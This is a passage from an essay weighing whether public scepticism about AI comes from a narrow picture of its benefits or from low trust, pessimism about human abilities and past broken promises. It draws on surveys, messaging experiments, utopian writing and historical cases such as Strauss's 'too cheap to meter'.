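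In the same survey, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16 percent expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50 and 5 percent. People were less pessimistic about problem-solving, with 38 percent expecting a decline and 29 percent an improvement.

Pew also asked people who rated AI's benefits as low to give their main reason. About a third said that AI would erode human abilities and connections. Because that reason is a harm, a low rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone failed to imagine benefits. They may have thought of several and subtracted what they expect to lose.

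Experts share some of the public's worries about AI's effects on human abilities. Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* reports a July 2025 survey of 1,005 US adults about twelve human capacities. For all twelve, more people expected AI's effects to be mainly negative than mainly positive. The university had already asked several hundred experts the same questions. A chart in the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares the two groups. The table shows the share of each group who expected AI's effect to be more negative than positive.

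| Human capacity | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 50% |
| Willingness to think deeply about complex subjects | 53% | 50% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 49% | 45% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48% | 30% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 45% | 30% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 43% | 48% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 41% | 48% |

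Experts were much more hopeful than the public about creativity and problem-solving, but almost as worried about empathy and deep thought, and slightly more worried about confidence and shared values. The experts weren't a random sample, so small differences mean little. Still, if half of a group that has thought hard about AI's effects expects it to damage social and emotional intelligence, we can't attribute the public's worry to ignorance.

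This complicates the idea that people picture AI too narrowly. Many of the wider benefits would be changes to people's minds and relationships, and people do expect AI to change both, but for the worse. Respondents were judging what is likely, not what is possible, so the fact that only 5 percent expect AI to improve relationships doesn't show that the others can't imagine it. Someone could easily imagine an AI that helps shy people make friends and still predict, based on what phones have done, that actual AI will keep them at home.

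People also worry much more about these losses than about missed opportunities. In Pew's survey, 51 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that people would become less able to do things on their own, while only 21 percent were as concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI. This could be because respondents hadn't thought of the benefits, as the imagination thesis suggests, or because they had and considered them less important than the losses.

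Like the worry about jobs, the worry about human abilities is common among people who like AI, which weakens it as an explanation for scepticism. British students use AI heavily, and 46 percent of female students said it was making them worse at thinking for themselves. Yet female students were more positive about AI's effect on humanity than the general public was.

Much of the worry also concerns other people. King's College London asked half of its sample about people in general, and 60 percent said AI tools were making people worse at thinking for themselves. Only 27 percent of the other half, who were asked about their own thinking, said the same of themselves. Some may have missed their own decline, but most people who worry about this effect apparently haven't noticed it in themselves.

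### Control and pace

Another explanation is that people want AI's benefits but think it is developing too fast and with too little oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64 percent of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

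Most of these people seem to object to the conditions, not to the technology itself. The institute asked separately about "expert-level" AI, and 40 percent said its development should stop until it was proven safe, while only 17 percent said nobody should ever develop it. The survey also asked people to rate reasons for and against building advanced AI. The highest-rated reasons in favour were solving major social and scientific problems and creating abundance, and the highest-rated reasons against were extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Many of those who wanted to wait had therefore just considered very large benefits.

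The institute campaigns for this kind of limit, and "until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with when nobody mentions a downside. When King's College London mentioned slower innovation, two thirds of the British public still wanted close regulation, and 13 percent wanted companies to be free to move as fast as possible. But employers wanted regulation just as much, so wanting it doesn't distinguish sceptics from enthusiasts.

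Some objections to AI are moral. Eom and colleagues found that 59 percent of Americans thought the use of AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, while 66 percent thought it would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". At least a quarter must have agreed with both statements. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can imagine only minor conveniences, although "current limits" is vague. The survey had also introduced AI with everyday examples, such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music.

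Eom and colleagues also asked whether creating AI was wrong "regardless of the potential benefits". About 27 percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed. If those who agreed meant it literally, no description of the benefits could change their minds. But the benefits do matter to a much larger group, including the 36 percent of respondents who said the benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI.

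### The deficit model

Scientists and officials have often assumed that people object to a technology because they don't know enough about it, and that teaching them more will win them over. Critics call this the deficit model. The imagination thesis can be read as a version of this model in which people lack a picture of the benefits rather than scientific facts.

The sociologist Brian Wynne developed the best-known criticism of this model by studying sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on their hills, and the government banned the sale of affected sheep. Officials said the restrictions would last about three weeks, but some lasted for decades. The officials had based their estimate on clay soils, which trap caesium, but on the peaty hills it kept passing into the grass. The farmers knew a lot about their land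 and how their sheep grazed, but the scientists rarely asked them. Many farmers also remembered official secrecy about a fire at a nearby nuclear site in 1957.

Wynne argued that the farmers were judging the institutions behind the science by their record, and had good reason to be wary. An official might have thought they distrusted the science because they didn't understand it, but a lecture on caesium would not have addressed their concern. In the same way, describing life at 150 would not answer somebody who doubts AI companies because of how social media turned out.

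If the deficit model were right about AI, more educated people should see less risk. In the Wisconsin survey they didn't:

| Americans who rated AI highly for ... | Risk to society | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 48% | 21% |
| Some college | 49% | 26% |
| Four-year degree or more | 48% | 28% |
| Low regard for the authority of science | 53% | 18% |
| High regard for the authority of science | 48% | 37% |

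Educated people saw somewhat more benefit in AI, as the imagination thesis would predict, but no less risk. Regard for science made a larger difference to perceived benefit than education did, which fits Wynne's view that trust matters more than knowledge. But this comparison is partly circular, because the measure of regard for science includes confidence that science and technology benefit society, and people with that confidence will naturally expect more good from AI.

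Other surveys also suggest that knowing more about AI makes people both more hopeful and more worried. The Future of Life Institute found that people who knew more about AI tended to see both its upsides and its downsides, and wanted tighter safeguards. In Britain, graduate workers were more excited than other workers about AI making their jobs easier or more interesting (41 percent against 28), but also more worried about losing those jobs to AI (45 percent against 34).

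Some gaps in public knowledge probably make people less worried about AI. King's College London asked people to guess what share of British workers have jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance. The median guess was 35 percent, while the International Monetary Fund's estimate is about 70 percent. Correcting this mistake might well frighten people, although "enhance" includes many harmless kinds of help.

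Using AI may reassure people in a way that reading about it doesn't. In the Anthropic Public Record, people who used AI daily at work were less worried about job loss than non-users. British students, 77 percent of whom use AI at least a few times a month, are more positive about it than the public. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, and more use doesn't always go with less worry. Pew found that Americans under 30 use AI more than those over 65 but are also more likely to think it will harm creativity (61 percent versus 42 percent).

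According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans as a whole are turning against AI even as they find more uses for it and recognise its practical benefits. A narrow view of the benefits doesn't easily explain this growing hostility, because people with the same view were less hostile before.

### Countries that welcome AI

Opinions of AI vary widely between countries. In a 2025 survey of 30 countries by the polling firm Ipsos, 59 percent of respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. People in Southeast Asia were among the most optimistic. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80 percent expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years.

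If people in these countries were more optimistic because they pictured wider benefits, that would be good evidence for the imagination thesis. "Profoundly" might suggest something bigger than better software, but Ipsos didn't ask what would change. The specific benefits it asked about were ordinary ones, such as saving time and improving people's jobs. In China, 78 percent of people thought AI would save them time, compared with 56 percent worldwide. A third of Americans thought it would improve their job, compared with 40 percent worldwide.

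Companionship is the least conventional benefit in Stanford HAI's report. More than 20 percent of people in Nigeria, India and the United Arab Emirates were extremely excited about using AI for companionship, while 36 percent of Americans were not excited at all. More than 60 percent of people in those three countries also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, whereas 67 percent of Americans expected the opposite. People in the three countries may be open to a wider range of benefits, or they may expect AI to go well for them and so answer every question about it more warmly.

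Trust in government fits the pattern better. In an Ipsos survey, 81 percent of respondents in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 percent in the United States, the lowest figure. However, people can apparently come to trust a product without trusting the officials who regulate it. Japan's figure was almost as low, at 32 percent, yet Morning Consult reports that trust in AI is rising there as more people use it. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each gained 15.5 points in their share of Japanese users in a year.

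Morning Consult finds distrust of AI almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. Amodei, Bostrom and others have published most of their descriptions of AI's wider benefits in these same countries. If such descriptions made a country more favourable to AI, we might expect less distrust there than elsewhere, although very few people in any country have read them.

Disappointment may also explain some of the scepticism. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that the share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 38 percent in 2026, and suggests that AI isn't living up to the hype. Only 35 percent felt that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives, compared with an average of 54 percent across 32 countries. Promising greater benefits is unlikely to persuade people who feel let down by modest promises.

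Comparisons between countries can't settle whether scepticism comes from a failure to imagine AI's benefits, because countries differ in many other ways. Where incomes have risen quickly, people may expect new technology to keep raising them. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach people who are younger, more educated and more urban than the population as a whole, as Stanford HAI warns about a similar study.

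### Separating a narrow picture from low trust

A survey could ask people which benefits of AI they have thought of, how much they trust those in charge of it, and how they feel about AI overall. Researchers could then compare people who have equal trust but have thought of different benefits. But distrust may discourage people from thinking about benefits, so even this comparison wouldn't show whether the distrust or the failure to think of benefits came first.

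An experiment could do better. Researchers would first ask a few thousand people what good they thought advanced AI might do, then give each of them one of four descriptions at random:

| Benefits described | Companies keep control and most of the gains | An independent body checks safety and everyone gets an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Better medicine and faster work | A | B |
| The same, plus healthy lives of 150 years | C | D |

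If a narrow picture causes much of the scepticism, C should win more support than A, and D more than B. The effect should be strongest among people who hadn't mentioned longer lives at the start. If low trust is the main cause, B should win more support than A, and D more than C, while the extra years should make little difference. The extra years might also win people over only when they expect to share them, in which case D would do better than B but C would do no better than A. The bus driver might even like C less than A, because companies he distrusts would control a more powerful AI, one that can double lifespans.

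The descriptions should leave out life without required work, since most Americans reject it and their dislike would obscure the result. Researchers would also need to ask whether participants believed the descriptions. Someone who thinks the economy is rigged may not believe they would get an equal share, and the experiment would then underestimate the effect a credible promise could have.

Existing experiments have used parts of this design. Efendic and colleagues varied what people read about a technology's benefits, but not who controlled the technology. Blue Rose tested more than a thousand political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its report doesn't cover whether these messages changed anyone's opinion of AI.

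## Does describing better futures change attitudes?

If people are sceptical about AI because they imagine too narrow a range of benefits, describing a wider range should make them less sceptical. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this by describing the wider benefits and then measuring attitudes to AI. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 described more ordinary benefits or asked people to imagine risks.

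### Good news about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's effects on the environment. People who read the good news became more optimistic about those effects and keener on appliances that use AI. They also became more supportive of government subsidies for adopting AI and less supportive of regulation. The bad news had the opposite effect on support for both policies.

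So a message about benefits can change what people want governments to do. But cleaner technology is a familiar benefit, and hearing about it adds little to anyone's idea of what AI could offer. Such a message might well have the same effect on people who could already imagine many benefits.

It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Scepticism could still depend on trust, because scientists and journalists are both outsiders. The bus driver distrusts the companies that would profit from AI, and he might have reacted differently to the same message from one of them.

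In an older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". The difference could have come from the hopeful text, the frightening text or both. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text.

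People may also take in a new idea about AI without giving up their old ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The main question was whether talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased software. It didn't, and participants remained much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophic risks. If hopes work the same way, the driver could read about living to 150, like the idea, and still worry about his job just as much.

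Remote possibilities also seem to move people less than near ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports testing messages about AI's risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about extinction ranked last in every demographic group. Descriptions of radically longer lives may have the same problem, since such lives are also far from most people's daily concerns.

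Anyone who runs the missing experiment will first have to tell participants what AI is. If one participant imagines a chatbot and another a robot surgeon, the same description of the future will mean different things to them. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey that asked 250 people how they define AI. The researchers thought the survey necessary because their earlier work had found that the public didn't understand AI well.

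### Writing yourself into the future

One way to make a remote future feel closer is to have people write about their own lives in it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people do this. A participant answers questions about her circumstances, and the system writes the opening of a story in which an event disrupts her life. She continues the story, and whenever she pauses, the system suggests a few words that she can accept or ignore.

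The researchers tested it on two risks. In an experiment with 1,007 adults, one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In another, with 894 adults, one group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the same subject, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

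Afterwards, participants rated how close the risk felt to their own lives and how much they supported policies to deal with it. The table gives the system's effect in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support | Reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
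| Policy support | Writing about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 would move a typical participant from the middle of the comparison group to above about 70 percent of it, while an effect of 0.10 would move them above only 54 percent.

Both risks came to feel closer by about the same amount, but support for policy rose much more for satellites than for science funding. So making people imagine something vividly doesn't reliably change what they think should be done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also measured attitudes to satellites with seven sliders and attitudes to science funding with two questions, so part of the difference may come from better measurement.

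A comparison between participants gives the imagination thesis more support. Among people who knew little about science funding, writing the story raised support for funding by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. Among those who knew more, the effect was close to zero. We would expect this if imagination exercises mainly help people who haven't already thought about the subject. Most people in the British survey by Cave and colleagues hadn't come across the idea that AI might let us live for ever, so many might respond to a story about much longer lives. But most people now know something about AI and have opinions about it, and it isn't clear whether familiarity with AI or with this particular idea would matter more.

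A story about a disaster may also affect people more than a story about an improvement, because bad events tend to hold attention better. Researchers could test this fairly easily, since the system is open source and reads its scenario from a plain text file. They could replace the cyberattack with someone celebrating a 120th birthday in good health.

### Hope without a plan

The effect of hopeful messages may not last. *UK Compass*, which draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults in December 2025, describes a test of five policy messages about AI. Respondents rated how persuasive each message was from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages that offered a positive vision but no concrete plan, and named nobody responsible for delivering it, did well while people were listening but then "collapsed on reflection" and split respondents along party lines. The most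 successful messages named a responsible person or organisation, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy.

Respondents may have had second thoughts because they doubted that the benefits would reach them. In the same survey, 68 percent thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and only 10 percent thought the main beneficiaries would be the working or middle class. Someone who believes this can like a hopeful message at first and then wonder who will pay for it.

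That explanation is plausible, but five messages can differ in many ways besides whether they include a plan, and some may just have been better written. Also, the respondents rated how persuasive the messages were, which doesn't show that the messages changed anyone's opinion of AI. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about experiments that measure attitudes immediately after people read something hopeful, because the hope may be strongest then.

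### Which imagined societies move people

Research outside AI gives some idea of what a persuasive vision would have to contain. In 2013 the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues published eight studies in which 595 people imagined society in 2050 if, for example, climate change had been curbed or marijuana legalised. Participants rated how this society would differ from the present one in crime, inequality, technology, and people's values and character. The researchers then compared those ratings with what participants supported at the time.

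People who thought a change would make others more benevolent, meaning warmer and more moral, were more willing to support it. No other expectation, including better technology or less crime, was consistently linked to support across all the cases.

If the same is true of AI, the usual descriptions of its benefits leave out what matters most. In his essay, Amodei discusses cures, economic growth and longer lives, but he says much less about whether people would treat one another better. Far more Americans expect AI to damage relationships than to improve them, and that expectation could contribute more to scepticism than doubts about a cure for cancer. However, Bain's results are correlations, and people may expect a cause to produce a kinder society because they already support it.

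In 2018 the psychologist Julian Fernando and colleagues prompted some participants to think about their ideal society. This made them more critical of their actual society and more willing to try to change it. A further study suggested that the effect depends on imagining the ideal first and then comparing the present with it. The team later found that an ecological utopia motivated people to change society more than a high-tech one did.

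Someone who imagines a utopia where everyone has time for their friends could decide that AI will help bring it about, or could join a union and campaign for a shorter working week. Both would count as engagement with society, but only the first is support for AI. Getting people to imagine better futures might therefore produce more critics of AI companies.

In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), the hero falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in the Boston of 2000, where people have music piped into their homes by telephone, receive equal incomes from a nationally owned economy, and retire at 45. Enthusiastic readers founded well over a hundred clubs, which campaigned mainly for public ownership of industry.

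Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter* discusses a more recent vision of plenty that also serves as criticism. The American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson regret that liberals have lost their optimism about a high-tech future of abundance for all. They use that future to attack the rules and procedures that, in their view, stop American governments from building things.

### Contests, podcasts and working backwards

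Several organisations are trying to supply better visions of the future. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of a good world in 2045. Entrants had to assume that advanced AI had existed for at least five years and that there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. They submitted a timeline from 2022, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to set questions about how their world worked, and a piece of art, music or video.

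Entrants had to explain in the timeline how the world got from the present to 2045, which most utopias leave out. Their stories supplied the everyday detail missing from most of the good futures that students in Budapest described. But Karnofsky's survey suggests that such detail can put readers off, and the contest wasn't designed to measure how readers reacted. It also ruled out catastrophe in advance, and so avoided the question that worries many sceptics most. The institute evidently sees no conflict between imagining a good future with AI and campaigning to slow AI development.

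The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* programme publishes a podcast in which experts describe the future they would like and how their work contributes to it. Many of the subjects have little to do with new technology. Recent guests have discussed how Poland and Hungary are rebuilding their democracies and whether we should choose politicians by lottery.

Beatrice Erkers, who runs the programme, asked Liu and Palmer what human flourishing would look like. She writes that they talked about work far more than she had expected. Much of the published conversation is about what is wrong with the present. Liu says that customer service workers were respected professionals forty years ago, and that companies then made them follow scripts, after which they were easy to replace with a language model. He thinks the current hostility to Silicon Valley expresses a deeper loss of meaning, dignity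 and participation. This fits Fernando's finding, since Liu and Palmer both have excellent imaginations and still responded to a question about a good future by criticising the present.

A third method, backcasting, tries to connect a vision with a plan. Forecasters start from the present and ask what is likely to happen, whereas backcasters agree on a future they want and work out how to reach it. Energy researchers developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s, when forecasts mostly extended existing trends. Suppose a city wants to use it for self-driving buses:

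1. Residents, drivers and officials agree on a goal for 2045, such as cheap buses all night, with no driver made poorer by the change.
2. They compare this with the present, in which a private company would own the software and drivers would simply lose their jobs.
3. They work backwards. For drivers to share the savings in 2045, the city might need to own part of the fleet by 2035, so it would have to write that into the contracts it signs in 2030.
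4. They decide what to do this year, and change the plan if a step turns out to be impossible.

The bus driver would help choose the goal instead of judging a future somebody else designed. The exercise would also produce the named responsibilities and concrete plan that the unsuccessful messages in *UK Compass* lacked. But the participants have to agree on a future first, and they may agree much more easily on cheap buses than on whether anybody should live to 150. The city can write a contract, but other steps may depend on things it can't control, such as how fast companies develop advanced AI.

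### The case for hope

*Positive visions for AI* argues that describing a future can help bring it about. People who discuss only disasters may neglect good outcomes they could work towards, or draw attention to the technology they fear. The post mentions that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he became interested in AI through Yudkowsky, one of the technology's most pessimistic critics. It adds that AI systems learn partly from what people write about AI, so gloomy predictions might influence how those systems behave.

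These mechanisms are possible, but they concern whether a vision changes the future, not whether it makes the public less sceptical. The post's reception also shows how hard it is to satisfy readers. One commenter complained that it still avoided radical visions, and asked for living dinosaurs, a gigantic roller coaster and a simulated Hogwarts. The post's writers replied that a future centred on entertainment wouldn't move them.

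Cave wants visions that take account of how badly earlier utopias turned out, and draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to propose a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope". He argues that if advanced AI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. He focuses on the conditions in which people can flourish, which should be easier to agree on than a complete design, for the same reason that Karnofsky's respondents liked "no one goes hungry" more than any full utopia.

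The philosopher Karl Popper, who also had the twentieth century's dictatorships in mind, drew the more cautious lesson that governments should work on specific evils such as poverty and disease, one at a time, and correct their mistakes as they went. He feared that planners pursuing an ideal society would end up using force against people who disagreed with it. On Popper's view, the public's preference for cures over new modes of existence might be sensible.

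Cave's essay may also put off people who distrust AI companies, because its publisher, the DeepMind Institute, is a platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind. The institute does warn readers not to treat its essays as Google's official view. It has also published an assessment by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas of eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI, which may be more relevant to many sceptics than Cave's essay.

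### The case for restraint

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. Two of them are that a company's enthusiasm sounds like propaganda and that talk of radical futures sounds too much like science fiction. A third is that he thinks time spent on the risks achieves more, because market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever anybody says, while the risks depend heavily on what people do now.

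That may be right about new drugs, which companies have a strong incentive to sell. It is less convincing for benefits such as an equal share of the wealth or fairer courts, which depend on politics and so on what people do now.

His remaining reason is to avoid grandiosity. He dislikes it when people in AI talk like prophets leading everyone to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous for companies to see themselves as shaping the world alone or to treat technical goals in religious terms.

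The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the utopian aims themselves. In a 2024 paper, they argue that the race to build AI that can do almost anything grew out of seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their view, the promise of utopia helps companies justify exploiting workers, building biased systems and concentrating power, and talk of "safety" helps them avoid responsibility. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems for well-defined tasks.

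The history is the weaker part of Gebru and Torres's case, because an idea can have disreputable origins and still be right, and someone can want a longer life without having heard of transhumanism. Their argument about testing doesn't depend on the history. They also know the literature on utopia well, so a fuller description of AI's benefits would only add detail to what they already reject. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, is equally suspicious of people who warn about superintelligence, and tells readers that "AI safety" is not what they think it is.

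### What a promise buys

Sociologists who study expectations in science and technology treat descriptions of the future as part of how a technology gets built. Supporters of a new technology have few results to show at first, so they have to raise money on what it might do. Investors and governments who believe them provide funds, and the public may tolerate some disruption while it waits for the benefits. Other companies then plan around the promise and engineers come under pressure to meet it, which can help make it come true.

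If the results disappoint, supporters may find it harder to get money and patience next time. Hopeful descriptions of AI could therefore reduce scepticism for a few years and increase it afterwards. That increase may already have begun among some Britons, if Ipsos is right that AI isn't living up to the hype in Britain.

Warnings about AI can also persuade people to let companies keep building it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology "prophets" for presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. Anyone who accepts both claims has a reason to let those companies carry on.

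In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter" at home. This is probably the most famous broken promise in energy. He also expected those children to know of great famines only from history, to travel fast and safely, and to live far longer once scientists understood what causes ageing. Amodei's essay, written seventy years later, covers many of the same topics.

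Strauss was describing the next generation's lives. He meant that electricity would cost so little that measuring each household's use would not be worthwhile, not that it would be free. A few days later, on *Meet the Press*, he compared it to water, which many homes received without a meter. He was answering a question about ordinary reactors, and the historian Thomas Wellock concludes that his prediction was about those reactors. Some people, including his son, later said that he had been thinking of nuclear fusion, on which the government was doing secret research. Other officials at the time were much more cautious and expected nuclear power to cost about as much as coal power.

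Opponents of nuclear power have quoted the phrase ever since as proof that the industry can't be trusted. It is hard to say how much harm this did, because expensive reactors and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl gave people better reasons for distrust. But the public came to remember one official's hope for the next generation as a promise that the whole industry had broken. Amodei's predictions depend on advanced AI arriving and on almost everything then going right. If the bus driver hears that AI will let him live to 150 but doesn't hear those conditions, he may later remember the prediction as a broken promise too.
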